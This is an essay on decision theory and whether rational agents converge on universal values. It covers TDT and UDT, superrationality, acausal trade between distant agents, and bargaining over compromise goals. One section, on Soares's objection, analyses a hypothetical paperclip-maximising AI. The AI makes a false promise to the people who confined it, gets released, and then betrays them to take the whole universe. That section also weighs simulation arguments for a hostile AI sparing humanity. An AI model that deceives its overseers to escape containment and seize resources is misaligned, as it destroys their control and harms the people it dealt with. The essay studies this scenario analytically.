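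These objections weaken the counting argument, but an opponent of universal values needs only one mind that understands an argument and isn't moved by it. A better objection is that Yudkowsky was discussing every physically possible mind, while believers in universal values usually mean only the rational ones. An irrational mind that ignores an argument wouldn't refute them. They could still hope that the theory of rational choice restricts what an agent can want.

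### Preferring and deciding

The best hope of finding such a restriction is the claim that preferences and decisions can't be separated, which is partly true. A TDT agent's computation starts from its beliefs and preferences, so if the computation is on the platonic level, the preferences it contains are too.

But "preferences over all minds" can mean two things. It can mean preferences about how all minds fare, such as wanting their total happiness to be as high as possible. The platonic level contains that utility function, along with another that ranks every outcome the opposite way. It can also mean preferences that all minds share. These would exist only if every mind's computation contained them, and the fact that each computation contains some preferences doesn't show that they all contain the same ones.

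UDT also makes the distinction less clear. We have treated the weights that a UDT agent gives to the programs on its list as a prior, but they can also measure how much the agent cares about each program.

Suppose the agent gives weights of 1/2 to two programs, and its utilities for them are U1 and 3 × U2. Its total is

1/2 × U1 + 1/2 × 3 × U2 = 2 × (1/4 × U1 + 3/4 × U2).

Multiplying the value of every option by 2 doesn't change which is best. We can therefore describe the same agent in two ways. Either it thinks the two programs are equally likely and has three times as much at stake in the second, or it thinks the second is three times as likely and the stakes are the same. We can't tell from its choices alone which description is right.

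If Tegmark is right, both programs exist, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to be more likely to be real. It is then more natural to read the weights as how much an agent cares about each program.

Dai later gave an example where the agent has no separate beliefs at all. Someone offers three boxes. The first contains an apple and the second an orange, and both are free. The third costs a penny and contains an apple or an orange, depending on a coin that has already been tossed. We can represent the two possible results by two programs:

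| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First box | apple | apple |
| Second box | orange | orange |
| Third box | apple, minus a penny | orange, minus a penny |

Suppose the agent cares only about the fruit and the money. If p is its probability for the first program, the third box is worth p × U(apple) + (1 − p) × U(orange), minus the value of a penny. An average can't be higher than the larger of the two numbers, so the third box is always worse than the better of the other two. But a UDT agent can have preferences over pairs of histories, and it may like having an apple in one program and an orange in the other. If it pays the penny for that reason, no combination of p and a utility function for fruit can explain its choice.

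Some readers objected that an ordinary agent could also choose the third box, for example because it liked opaque boxes. Dai answered that the box was only a way of presenting the problem and that three identical buttons would work as well. His example still depends on giving up a standard axiom of expected utility theory, under which an agent should not prefer a mixture of two options to both of them. People who find the axiom compelling will think the agent is irrational.

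For these agents, then, there may be no clear line between what they believe and what they want. But this makes universal values less likely. If the weights are degrees of care, then agents with the same evidence who have made no mistake can differ even in their beliefs, where one might have expected them to agree.

Counterfactual mugging shows how this can affect a decision. If we treat heads and tails as two programs, with weights h and t that sum to 1, paying is worth 10,000t − 100h. Two agents can both follow UDT and understand the problem, yet choose differently. An agent that cares equally about both programs pays, as before. For an agent that cares 200 times as much about the heads program, paying is worth about 50 − 100 = −50, so it refuses.

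An advocate of universal values could answer that there is one correct set of weights. A common proposal is to favour simple programs by giving a program n bits long a weight proportional to 2^−n. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a different language makes one program ten bits longer and leaves another the same length, the first program's weight falls by a factor of 1,024 relative to the second's. Even if everyone agreed on the language, the weights would determine only how much each program counts, not whether it is better for a program to contain more paperclips or fewer.

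### Preferences over all of mathematics

Dai took the idea furthest in the last example of *Towards a New Decision Theory*. If all mathematical structures exist physically, the designer has to give the agent preferences over all of them. Dai suggests a utility function over combinations of sentences in formal set theory, which can describe nearly all of mathematics. An agent with this utility function would try to "optimize" mathematics.

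The agent can affect only the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. It cannot make 91 a prime number, for example. But many structures contain the agent's own computation, and what happens in them depends on what that computation returns.

Dai proposed Level IV as the default setting for a general decision theory, because nobody can rule out that all mathematical structures exist. He added that people might have preferences about mathematical structures directly, in which case it wouldn't matter whether the structures existed physically.

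This may be the closest that either theory comes to what the commenter hoped for. Every agent would have preferences about the same timeless things, but agents could still rank them differently. Three structures can be ranked in six ways without ties, and ten can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Moving from one universe to all of mathematics therefore leaves much more room for disagreement.

Dai also considered it an open problem to turn vague human preferences into precise ones about mathematical structures. If the structures themselves determined what to prefer, the designer would only have to tell the agent to work out what that was.

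Rationality may still restrict the form of an agent's preferences. Suppose someone divides the value of money she will get in t days by 1 + t. She prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only 55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 is about 3.23. After 30 days she will prefer the $100, although she has learned nothing new.

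She can avoid these reversals by multiplying the value by the same factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.9, $110 is always worth 99% as much as $100 a day earlier, so she always prefers the $100. Economists call this exponential discounting. It is universal in the sense that any agent who discounts the future and wants to avoid such reversals has to discount this way. But it doesn't affect what the agent wants, so two exponential discounters can have opposite goals, such as collecting stamps and destroying them.

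### Agents with arbitrary goals

Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent agent couldn't keep such an arbitrary goal. Two participants in another online discussion disagreed about this. One claimed they could write down TDT agents with preferences about purely mathematical worlds. Such an agent might run on an idealised computer and care only about how long it ran and whether it output a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Another might care only about how many 1s there were in digit sequences that matched what it had observed so far.

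The other participant, a sceptic, thought these were just programs that manipulated symbols, and that calling them agents was like calling Saturn an agent. The sceptic accepted that such programs could solve narrow problems like tic-tac-toe, but doubted that anyone could build a generally intelligent machine with a goal as simple as proving Goldbach's conjecture. The mathematics of expected utility might be a convenient way to label some programs, but to the sceptic that didn't show that beliefs and preferences really existed in the world. The sceptic thought many apparent goals would lead an intelligent agent to defeat itself, and that universal values would be whatever survived this. When the first participant asked whether such an agent would defeat itself or just act less selfishly than one might expect, the sceptic was unsure how to interpret the question.

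The first participant responded by asking whether one of these programs, run on an idealised computer, would in fact output a proof of the conjecture, and if so, whether it would still do so on a real computer. Someone who thought this reasoning failed would have to say where. It might fail when the goal became complicated, the reasoning difficult, or the program too entangled with its surroundings. If it didn't fail anywhere, and the programs reliably did whatever achieved their apparent goals, it was hard to see what the dispute was about.

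We can make the construction exact for simple worlds with Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based algorithm, which takes a list of outcomes from best to worst. With the list 3, 2, 1, 0, it cooperates against an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose we reverse the list to 0, 1, 2, 3 and change nothing else. The agent now wants the lowest score it can get. It can't prove that either act leads to 0, because its copy always makes the same choice. But it can prove that defecting leads to 1, so it defects. The algorithm works the same way with either order. The reversed agent reasons just as well as the original and gets the best outcome available by its own ranking.

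This doesn't fully answer the sceptic. No computer could run the algorithm, and the world it faces is tiny. Nobody has written down a TDT or UDT agent that could cope with a world like ours, so the claim that we can write down such agents holds only in simplified settings. A mind that could solve hard problems for itself might also have to revise its concepts as it learned, and its idea of what counts as a proof might change too.

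But even if intelligent agents tend to lose their original goals, they needn't all end up with the same new ones. The sceptic would have to show that only one set of values avoids self-defeat. Some goals clearly defeat themselves, such as the goal of never achieving any goal, but this test doesn't favour proving Goldbach's conjecture over proving that there are infinitely many twin primes. An agent with either goal would take one box in Newcomb's problem if the prize were more computing time.

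### Morality as a fixed computation

Yudkowsky's theory of morality also relies on an abstract computation, but he doesn't conclude that every rational agent would share human values. In his view, people's values and ways of moral reasoning specify a particular computation, and the word "right" refers to that computation. Its result doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, just as the result of 2 + 3 doesn't depend on what a calculator shows.

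If someone damages a calculator so that it shows 6 for 2 + 3, the sum is still 5. Similarly, suppose a pill would make a woman want to kill people. When she asks whether taking it would make killing right, she is asking what the computation specified by her present values returns, not what she would approve of after taking it. The pill doesn't change what that computation returns.

People can therefore be wrong about morality. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Bob, who had a Christian upbringing but no longer considers its influence on his moral views valid. It still affects how he weighs the arguments about abortion, but he does not notice. Bob concludes that his values favour prohibiting abortion, but they might not if he removed this influence. He has made a mistake about the output of his own moral computation.

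To show that such a computation needn't motivate every mind, Yudkowsky invented a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The correct sizes are the prime numbers, though the pebble-sorters don't describe them that way. They might argue about a heap of 91 until one of them persuades the others to break it up by showing that 91 is 7 × 13. Humans can check this and agree that 91 isn't prime, but that gives them no reason to correct the heap, and the pebble-sorters likewise have no reason to care about murder.

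Whether a heap has the correct size is as timeless and objective as any mathematical fact, and Yudkowsky holds that the same is true of whether murder is wrong. Each species could learn all the facts about the other's computation without being motivated to act on them. Someone can therefore accept both TDT and this kind of objective morality and still reject universal values.

It's unclear how far even humans share the computation, which is a weakness of the theory. If two people's values specify different computations, they may be talking about different things when they argue about what is right. The theory works best if most moral disagreements are like Bob's, where someone has misjudged what their own values imply. Whether most are like this depends on human psychology, and the theory can't settle it.

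Agents with different values may also follow the same rules for practical reasons. One commenter suggested that almost any agent would adopt something like modern liberal morality if it lived in a liberal society and had no more power than an ordinary citizen, because its rules let people who want different things live together. An agent that became powerful enough to ignore everyone else would no longer have that reason. The pebble-sorters might agree to prevent murders if humans agreed to stop disturbing their heaps, but each side would make the deal to get more of what it already wanted.

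## Whether cooperating agents end up with one shared goal

After such a deal, the pebble-sorters and the humans would still want different things. But if agents everywhere made deals like this, and each acted on the same mixture of everyone's goals, they might all behave as if they had the same values. Some people have therefore argued that sufficiently wise agents would pursue a single goal, whatever each wanted at the start.

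### Superrationality

The idea goes back to superrationality, a principle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1983. It holds that people who reason alike should choose whatever is best for them if they all choose it. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts one of Hofstadter's thought experiments, in which twenty people receive a letter asking them to reply C or D without consulting each other. Anyone who replies C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and anyone who replies D adds $5 to their own. Each person cares only about their own money, and the letter says that Hofstadter picked people who think alike about odd problems like this one.

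A person gets $5 more by replying D, whatever the other 19 do. But if everyone reasons that way, each gets $5, whereas each would get 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone replied C. Someone who thinks her own reply is good evidence of what the others will reply should therefore choose C.

The correlation doesn't have to be strong. Suppose the probability that each of the others replies C is higher by d if she does. Replying C costs her $5 and raises her expected income from the others by 38d dollars, so she comes out ahead on average when d is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 participants, about a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. A CDT agent replies D in either case, because its reply has no effect on anyone else's.

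Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He applies it to a universe, or a collection of universes, so large that it contains many agents who reason as we do but whom we can never observe.

### Two agents with different goals

Suppose one agent wants as many gardens as possible and another wants as many libraries as possible. They live too far apart to affect or observe each other, but each cares about the total in both places. Each agent can build 10 gardens, 10 libraries, or 7 gardens and 7 libraries, because some of its land suits gardens and some suits libraries. The table shows the total number of gardens.

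| | Library agent builds 7 of each | Library agent builds 10 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Garden agent builds 7 of each | 14 | 7 |
| Garden agent builds 10 gardens | 17 | 10 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The garden agent gets 3 fewer gardens by building 7 of each, whatever the other agent does, but both agents get 14 of what they want if both do it and only 10 if neither does. If q is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, sharing gives the garden agent an expected 14q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + 7q gardens, and not sharing gives it 10q + 17(1 − q) = 17 − 7q. Sharing is better only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

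If both agents share, they engage in acausal trade, in which agents who can't affect or signal each other cooperate because of what each infers about the other. They also act as if they had a common compromise goal, such as maximising a weighted sum of the number of gardens and the number of libraries. If each kind of building had a weight of one half, building 10 of one kind would score 5 and building 7 of each would score 7, so both agents would share.

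### From a golden rule to a pact

In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher used this kind of reasoning to derive a version of the golden rule. When an agent decides whether to help someone, it also settles what agents who reason the same way would do if the positions were reversed. If it would want help in that position, it has a reason to give help now, even to someone who can never return the favour. Agents who follow this rule about how to treat others still keep their own goals.

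Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering slightly more, which is worth 1 to it, or do something worth 100 to distant agents with other values, such as creating a happy society that produces interesting art. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art may already have plenty of it, in a world that still contains a lot of suffering. If the two agents reason alike, each does better when they help each other's cause.

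He argues that to get the most from such exchanges, every participant should maximise the same weighted sum of all the participants' utility functions, with weights that give each of them the same gain. The agents need not be able to repay each other directly. Suppose agent A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, and that helping lowers the helper's utility by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. If all three help, each gains 4.

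Scott Alexander's April Fools' Day post *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) takes the idea to its extreme. It starts with two superintelligences that meet in space, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they can avoid the war by merging into a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. If there is enough material for 100 objects and a war would destroy a fifth of it, the first can expect 48 paperclips from fighting and the second 32 thumbtacks, whereas merging gives them 60 and 40.

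Alexander then supposes that one superintelligence ends up controlling each universe and can work out what the others are like by pure reasoning. The superintelligences find it more efficient to merge their values than to negotiate every possible trade, so each replaces its own values with an average of the whole group's. He claims that a selfish agent always does better by joining this pact than by staying out. He adds that the members might give the weak more than their share, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which he identifies with the moral law as utilitarians understand it.

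Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a commentary on the post, quotes an early statement of the same idea, that all sufficiently intelligent agents across all possible worlds would adopt "a single set of preferences". According to the statement, an agent with these preferences might not maximise expected utility. Alexander's example shows why. If a unit of material makes either a paperclip or a thumbtack, an agent that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks makes only paperclips. To get a mix, the superintelligences have to agree on how to divide the material as well as on the weights.

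### Changing how many agents want each thing

Now suppose three agents want gardens and one wants libraries, each with the same options as before. Without a deal, they build 30 gardens and 10 libraries. If all four build 7 of each, there will be 28 gardens and 28 libraries. The garden agents would then have two fewer gardens than without a deal, so the equal weights that worked for two agents no longer give everyone a reason to take part.

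Averaging the four agents' utility functions fails for the opposite reason. The average is 3/4 of the number of gardens plus 1/4 of the number of libraries, so building 10 gardens scores 7.5 and building 7 of each scores 7. All four agents would build only gardens, and the library agent would get no libraries instead of 10. If each agent measures utility by counting what it wants, Alexander is wrong that joining an average is always better than staying out.

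In one deal that benefits everyone, each agent spends half its time building both kinds and half building only gardens. The next table shows what happens if the agents choose the deal that gives both goals an equal gain.

| Agents who want gardens / libraries | Result without a deal | Result with equal gains | Time each agent spends building both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 10 gardens, 10 libraries | 14 gardens, 14 libraries | all of it |
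| 3 / 1 | 30 gardens, 10 libraries | 34 gardens, 14 libraries | half |
| 9 / 1 | 90 gardens, 10 libraries | 94 gardens, 14 libraries | one fifth |

What each agent builds under the compromise depends on how many agents want each thing. When three agents out of four want gardens, the agent who wants libraries builds 8.5 gardens and 3.5 libraries, because the others' work raises the total to 14 libraries. A weighted sum can support this deal if it gives gardens a weight of 70% and libraries 30%, since building 10 gardens and building 7 of each then both score 7. Because the two options score the same, the agents still need to agree on how to divide their time between them.

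The outcome also depends on who counts as an agent. Issawiki points out that if every individual counts in the pact, whoever multiplies fastest gets the largest share. If only one superintelligence per universe counts, the pact doesn't maximise what utilitarians usually mean by total utility.

### What a CDT agent would become

The argument assumes that capable agents would come to decide in this way, even if they started out following CDT. A CDT agent does have a reason to change itself, but only in how it responds to predictors that haven't examined it yet. If it can rewrite its own program at noon, it chooses one that takes one box against a predictor who will scan it at one o'clock, and both boxes against a predictor who scanned it at eleven.

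People call the result "son of CDT". It cooperates when its new program can influence what others expect of it, which covers most dealings with neighbours who can inspect it. But it never joins the trade in gardens and libraries, because it can never affect what the distant agent does. It calculates that it would lose 3 units by building 7 of each and gain nothing in return. Rewriting itself to share would lose it the same 3 units.

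In an online discussion of this point, one participant argued that a superintelligence would surely take other possible worlds into account and would therefore switch to TDT. Another replied that learning about TDT doesn't make an agent adopt it. The reply seems right, because a CDT agent can believe in any number of other worlds and still base its decisions only on what its acts cause.

Issawiki concludes that universes ruled by such agents would be isolated. Superintelligences elsewhere would ignore these agents, having no way to win their cooperation.

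Agents that cooperate acausally would not necessarily gain more resources and eventually replace the rest. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that a CDT agent can commit itself in advance to any policy it expects to profit from. Two CDT agents who can read each other's programs can also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since reading a program is an ordinary causal process. In a comment on the post, Anthony DiGiovanni adds that these commitments don't carry over to cases where the agent has no causal influence. He would expect competition to select against agents who pay in a single counterfactual mugging if they lose money by paying and never meet the predictor again.

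### A few CDT agents among many TDT agents

Competition can even favour CDT directly. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai describes a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents with a few CDT agents. They meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and nobody knows which agents are which.

Let c be the fraction of agents that follow CDT, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before. If the TDT agents cooperate, each averages 2(1 − c), and if they defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate when c is below one half. A CDT agent always defects, so it then averages 3(1 − c) + c = 3 − 2c, which is 1 more than a cooperating TDT agent gets. When 10% of the population follows CDT, the TDT agents average 1.8 and the CDT agents 2.8.

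A TDT agent can't raise its score by copying the CDT agents. If its computation returned "defect", the other TDT agents would defect too, and it would get 1. But if agents with higher scores leave more successors, the CDT agents become more common, even though the TDT agents make the best choice available to them in this population. Once CDT agents make up over half of the population, the TDT agents also defect and everyone gets 1.

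The result depends on the agents being unable to recognise each other. Programs that cooperate only when they can prove that their opponent will cooperate don't have this problem. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* expects something similar in acausal trade, where anyone who tries to exploit the others would automatically drop out of the group of partners. This protects the cooperators, but the compromise goal then includes only their values.

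### How closely the agents' choices match

In the example with gardens and libraries, q has to be above 5/7. The two agents have different goals, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition they run different computations, and neither can assume that the other's output will match its own. Oesterheld argues that agents with different goals can still reason alike about whether to cooperate. His proposal depends on this, because agents with the same goals would have little reason to trade.

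Agents that follow the same decision theory won't necessarily make the same choice. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that they can still differ in how they model the problem, which evidence about others they notice, and what shortcuts they take in their calculations. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* thinks that only a fairly small number of agents have choices that depend closely enough on one's own for cooperation. Agents could create this dependence by simulating each other, but they would first need to know a good deal about whom to simulate. Another commenter says that the studies Oesterheld cites of such cooperation on Earth give mixed results, and that it can't be relied on with few participants.

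A huge universe seems to make cooperation easier, as it did in the donation game. Suppose 100 agents want gardens and 100 want libraries, and that if one garden agent shares, the probability that each other agent shares is higher by d. That agent's sharing directly loses 3 gardens. The library agents add 100 × 7 × d gardens on average, but the other 99 garden agents are also more likely to share, which loses 99 × 3 × d. Sharing therefore increases the expected number of gardens when 403d is above 3, which means d above about 0.75%.

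But agents who want the same thing probably think more alike than agents who want different things. In the extreme case, if one garden agent shares, they all do, and their goal loses 300 gardens. The library agents make up for this only if 700d is above 300, so d must be above 3/7, or about 43 percentage points. This matches the requirement that q > 5/7 in the example with two agents. Even in a very large universe, then, a weak correlation with trading partners is enough only if it is more than 3/7 as strong as the correlation with allies. Nobody has measured either correlation for agents in other parts of the universe.

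### Agents with nothing to trade

Sharing helps in the example because each goal gets 7 + 7 = 14 instead of 10. If the agents could build only 5 of each, each goal would still get 10, so they would have no reason to share. Likewise, if two civilisations can turn any material, anywhere, equally efficiently into whatever they value, each might as well pursue its own goal at home.

Some goals rule out a bargain altogether. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible have nothing to offer each other, because whatever helps one harms the other by the same amount. A compromise goal that gives the first a weight of w is

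w × n − (1 − w) × n = (2w − 1) × n,

where n is the number of paperclips. If w is above one half, this is simply the first agent's goal, and if it is below one half, it is the second's. At exactly one half, every outcome scores zero and the compromise doesn't favour anything.

Some people answered this objection by saying that the proposal concerns only cases where cooperation benefits the agents, and that in other cases they would carry on as before. This answer defends the advice to cooperate, but it gives up the claim that all wise agents would adopt one goal. If the two paperclip agents also wanted their resources for something else, they could still gain by agreeing not to waste them on a war, but then they would no longer be completely opposed.

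An agent must also care about what happens where its partners live. Oesterheld notes that we can't benefit agents who don't care about our part of the universe. An agent that wants only its own pleasure, for example, doesn't care about gardens in another galaxy, so nobody there can give it anything it wants in return for its help.

Very powerful agents may also have little to gain from cooperating. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suggests that interest in cooperating falls as power rises, and that an agent certain of being the strongest would have none. An agent unsure whether it is the strongest may have more reason to cooperate. Suppose it would lose 1 unit of value by helping weaker agents and gain 10 from a stronger agent's help. If it can expect no help unless it gives some, helping is worthwhile when it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that a stronger agent exists and will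 treat it as it treats weaker agents. The commenter doubts that such uncertainty would exactly cancel the advantage of power, and expects the compromise to give more weight to powerful agents.

### More than one possible bargain

Three agents who want gardens and one who wants libraries get 30 gardens and 10 libraries if each builds only what it wants. If all four instead spend half their time building both kinds and the rest building only gardens, they get 34 gardens and 14 libraries. If they spend three quarters of their time on both kinds, they get 31 gardens and 21 libraries. Both deals are better for everyone than working separately, but the garden agents prefer the first and the library agent prefers the second. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, lies between them, with each agent spending about 60% of its time on both kinds.

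*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In a collective action problem, such as the original example with two agents, everyone prefers the same result and only has to find a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, the agents disagree about which of several good results to aim for. Greater intelligence may solve the first kind of problem but not the second, because the obstacle in a bargaining problem is what other agents want.

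How much a disagreement harms the agents depends on how they respond to it. Suppose the garden agents act on the first deal and the library agent acts on the second. Together they build 33.25 gardens and 15.75 libraries, which is still better for all of them than no deal. But if each refuses to cooperate on any terms but its own, they build only 30 gardens and 10 libraries. In a commitment race, agents have an incentive to refuse like this.

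The post also discusses Yudkowsky's proposal for agents who disagree about what is fair. Each starts by offering the division it considers fair. If the other doesn't accept, the agent offers something worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other instead of 100 each, then 96 and 98, and so on until they agree. Neither can gain by pretending to have a more selfish idea of fairness, and they avoid a fight. But an agent confident that the other would back down without this procedure may refuse to take part.

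A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives some support for using a weighted sum. If a group's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, it acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of their utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which the agents are bargaining over.

Cooperating agents may not form a single group. Issawiki suggests that two superintelligences might merge their values only with each other. It adds that a universal agreement would probably consist of instructions that vary with local resources, so its members would still behave differently.

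Critch's *Acausal normalcy* proposes, more modestly, that a civilisation should work out what distant civilisations in general would value or tolerate, instead of bargaining with one partner at a time. Each civilisation has some influence over the result, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. Whatever is already common is an obvious thing to agree on, and agreeing on it makes it more common.

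Critch expects the resulting norms to include respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. A rule that visitors need consent before entering a home concerns a boundary, unlike a rule about following fashions. On a larger scale, such a norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth. Norms like these leave each civilisation free to pursue its own goals at home, so they could spread widely without anyone's values becoming universal. Critch also doubts that they are compelling enough for artificial agents to discover and obey them automatically.

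A reviewer of the post thought Critch had been too quick to identify these norms with human moral philosophy, which reflects the peculiarities of humans and of life on Earth. Most civilisations might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals and share a norm against them that nobody on Earth has heard of. The reviewer also thought it plausible that boundaries would matter, but far from clear, since Critch had offered little mathematics to support the idea.

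### Cooperation without kindness

In 2022, Soares objected to a more hopeful version of the argument, which held that an artificial superintelligence following FDT or a similar theory would leave humanity part of the universe out of a general spirit of cooperation. He argued that such agents cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. For example, an FDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if someone fills them without predicting its choice, and it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma if its opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

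He applies this to people who have locked up an AI that wants only paperclips. They guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise to give them half the universe if they let it out. On average that gives them a quarter of the universe, so they release it. Because they can't read its mind, they would have released it even if it was certain to betray them. Once free, it can keep its promise and have half the universe for paperclips, or break it and have all of it, so it breaks the promise.

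To make a real trade, the people would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its side of the deal. Soares thinks that people who could do this could probably build an AI that shared their values, and would then have no need to bargain.

Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, replied that researchers may well learn to read an AI's intentions reliably enough. Noosphere89 also argued that an infinite universe would contain infinitely many humans and infinitely many hostile AIs, so the two sides would have equal bargaining power and should get half each. A commenter called interstice objected that this procedure gives no definite answer, because the AIs' half would have to be divided among infinitely many kinds of AI. Even with only two kinds of agent, infinite totals don't determine a ratio. The same agents can be listed with one AI after each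 human, so that humans make up half of the list, or with two AIs after each human, so that humans make up a third. Interstice preferred to assign each kind of agent a finite weight, which could give different kinds unequal power.

Other people thought Soares had shown only that humans wouldn't get a large share of the universe. A tiny share, perhaps a billionth, might be enough to keep everyone alive, and someone else might trade for it. For example, humans in another branch of the quantum multiverse might have built a safe superintelligence that was willing to make some paperclips in return. Soares agreed that survivors elsewhere might want to help, but the people in the unlucky branch would be relying on their generosity, and he doubted that the survivors could give much.

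*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* holds that Soares refuted several weak versions of the argument but not the strongest. It starts from a future in which humanity has built an aligned superintelligence, and argues that simulations give a hostile AI a good reason to spare people. Suppose sparing them takes a billionth of the AI's resources. If the AI thinks there is one chance in a million that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward this with 1% of a universe, the expected reward is ten times what it gives up. Soares had asked why an AI should expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than, say, making corkscrews. The paper's argument works only if the AI has some reason to think that simulators who care about humans are more common or more generous than the rest.

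Alexander also gives two reasons why the members of his pact might treat weak creatures well. Some members would have inherited altruistic values from the species that built them. A superintelligence might also refuse to join unless the others treat its creators well. Both reasons depend on some powerful agent already caring about the weak, which is consistent with Soares's objection. The right decision theory may help such an agent get others to treat the weak well, but it doesn't make an agent care about them.

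### What kind of fact the compromise would be

If the premises held and every capable agent acted on one compromise goal, some people would call this moral realism. A participant in one online discussion argued that most superintelligences would come from civilisations of social species, whose moral systems grew out of instincts such as returning favours. In this argument, the arbitrary goals of superintelligences that turned out badly would cancel out, so trade across the multiverse would tend towards one correct utility function, which any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover.

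However, arbitrary goals cancel out only if they directly oppose each other. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples can both get some of what they want. Issawiki discusses the possibility that most civilisations fail to give their superintelligences the values they intended. The compromise would then reflect those unintended values, and might look completely alien to us.

Another participant, discussing Drescher's book, described a compromise between all such traders as a mundane fact about which agents exist. The garden example supports this description, because adding two agents who want gardens changed what everyone should build, although nobody learned anything about whether gardens are better than libraries. If enough powerful agents wanted others to suffer, the compromise would include some suffering. Most moral realists think cruelty would still be wrong in that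 case, so the compromise isn't the kind of moral truth they believe in.

A contractarian, who thinks morality consists of the rules that agents would agree to, could accept it more easily. But many contractarians want an agreement between equals, and this one reflects how much each agent has to offer.

Alexander calls his merged superintelligence logically necessary, and he may have a point if every mathematical structure exists, because which agents exist would then be a mathematical fact that couldn't have been otherwise. But the agents' compromise would still depend on how much weight each structure gets, and mathematics doesn't seem to determine that. Even if the compromise were necessary, it would still be a fact about what agents want and can do for each other.

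### Acting on a goal and having it

One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* concludes that there is one best compromise morality, so a person's own values should affect her actions only very slightly, as one sample among countless others. This may be good advice if the premises hold, but she would follow the compromise because it serves her own values better than acting on them directly.

In another discussion, someone asked how an agent's values could affect the mixture if every agent made the same choices. If an agent is defined by how it decides, agents that decide alike would seem to have the same values. The answer was that agents with different values can make the same decision, and that their values had already affected which deal they accepted. If the library agent had wanted museums instead, all the agents would now be building some museums.

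We can also tell the difference by changing the circumstances. Suppose the garden agent learns that q is only 60%. Sharing then yields an expected 11.2 gardens and not sharing yields 12.8, so it goes back to building only gardens. An agent that valued gardens and libraries equally would keep building 7 of each, because whatever the other agent does, that produces 14 things it wants instead of 10.

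The distinction disappears if the agents rewrite themselves, as Alexander's superintelligences do. Their successor actually wants both paperclips and thumbtacks, and would keep wanting them even if the reasons for the merger no longer applied. Critch expects some agents to follow a common norm because it is useful and others to value it for its own sake, and notes that evolution and discussion can turn the first attitude into the second. Cooperation can therefore lead agents to share values as well as actions, but those values depend on who took part in the bargain and what they wanted beforehand.

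## Deciding before knowing one's own values

The agents who bargained over gardens and libraries all knew what they wanted. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a policy as if it had not yet learned certain facts, such as how a coin landed. If those facts included its own values, it wouldn't know which side of a bargain it was on, and agents with different goals might then all choose the same policy. Agents with indexical values have a selfish reason to start deciding in this sort of way. Indexical values are those that refer to the agent who holds them, such as a desire for one's own pleasure.

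### Copies that disagree about "me"

The comments on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* include an example. Someone is about to copy an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

Before the copying, the egoist has no reason to favour either copy, since both will remember being her. The copy that chooses can take 1 unit of pleasure for itself, an average of 0.5 per copy, or give the other copy 2 units, an average of 1. She therefore wants it to give the pleasure away. But after the copying, each copy uses "me" to refer only to itself, so the copy that chooses compares 1 unit with none and takes the pleasure.

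If the egoist can rewrite her own motives beforehand, she will replace "me" with something like "everyone who remembers being me this morning". She would give up as much as half a unit of pleasure per copy to make this change. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, abramdemski and JoshuaFox call her original problem dynamic inconsistency, which means having conflicting desires at different times.

In his post, Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The agent could value only what it will perceive, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the reward it observes. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Dai argues that both agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and that neither would approve of its own design. The third design, which is stable, gives the agent a fixed utility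 function over the whole world that includes a detailed description of the agent. But people can't start out this way, because nobody is born with such a description of themselves in their brain.

One reader answered that a brain doesn't need a description, because it can point to whoever it belongs to. A computer program can likewise refer to "the data stored at position 500" and will still find the same data if someone moves the whole computer. This explains how a newborn could be selfish, but it doesn't make selfishness stable. If someone copies the computer, each program points to the data on its own machine, just as each copy of the egoist means itself by "me".

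In the comments on *Where do selfish values come from*, another reader suggested that evolution explains selfishness, because agents that promote their own survival outlast agents with random preferences. Dai had already assumed this and was asking how selfishness works as a decision procedure, and what that implies about what selfish people really value.

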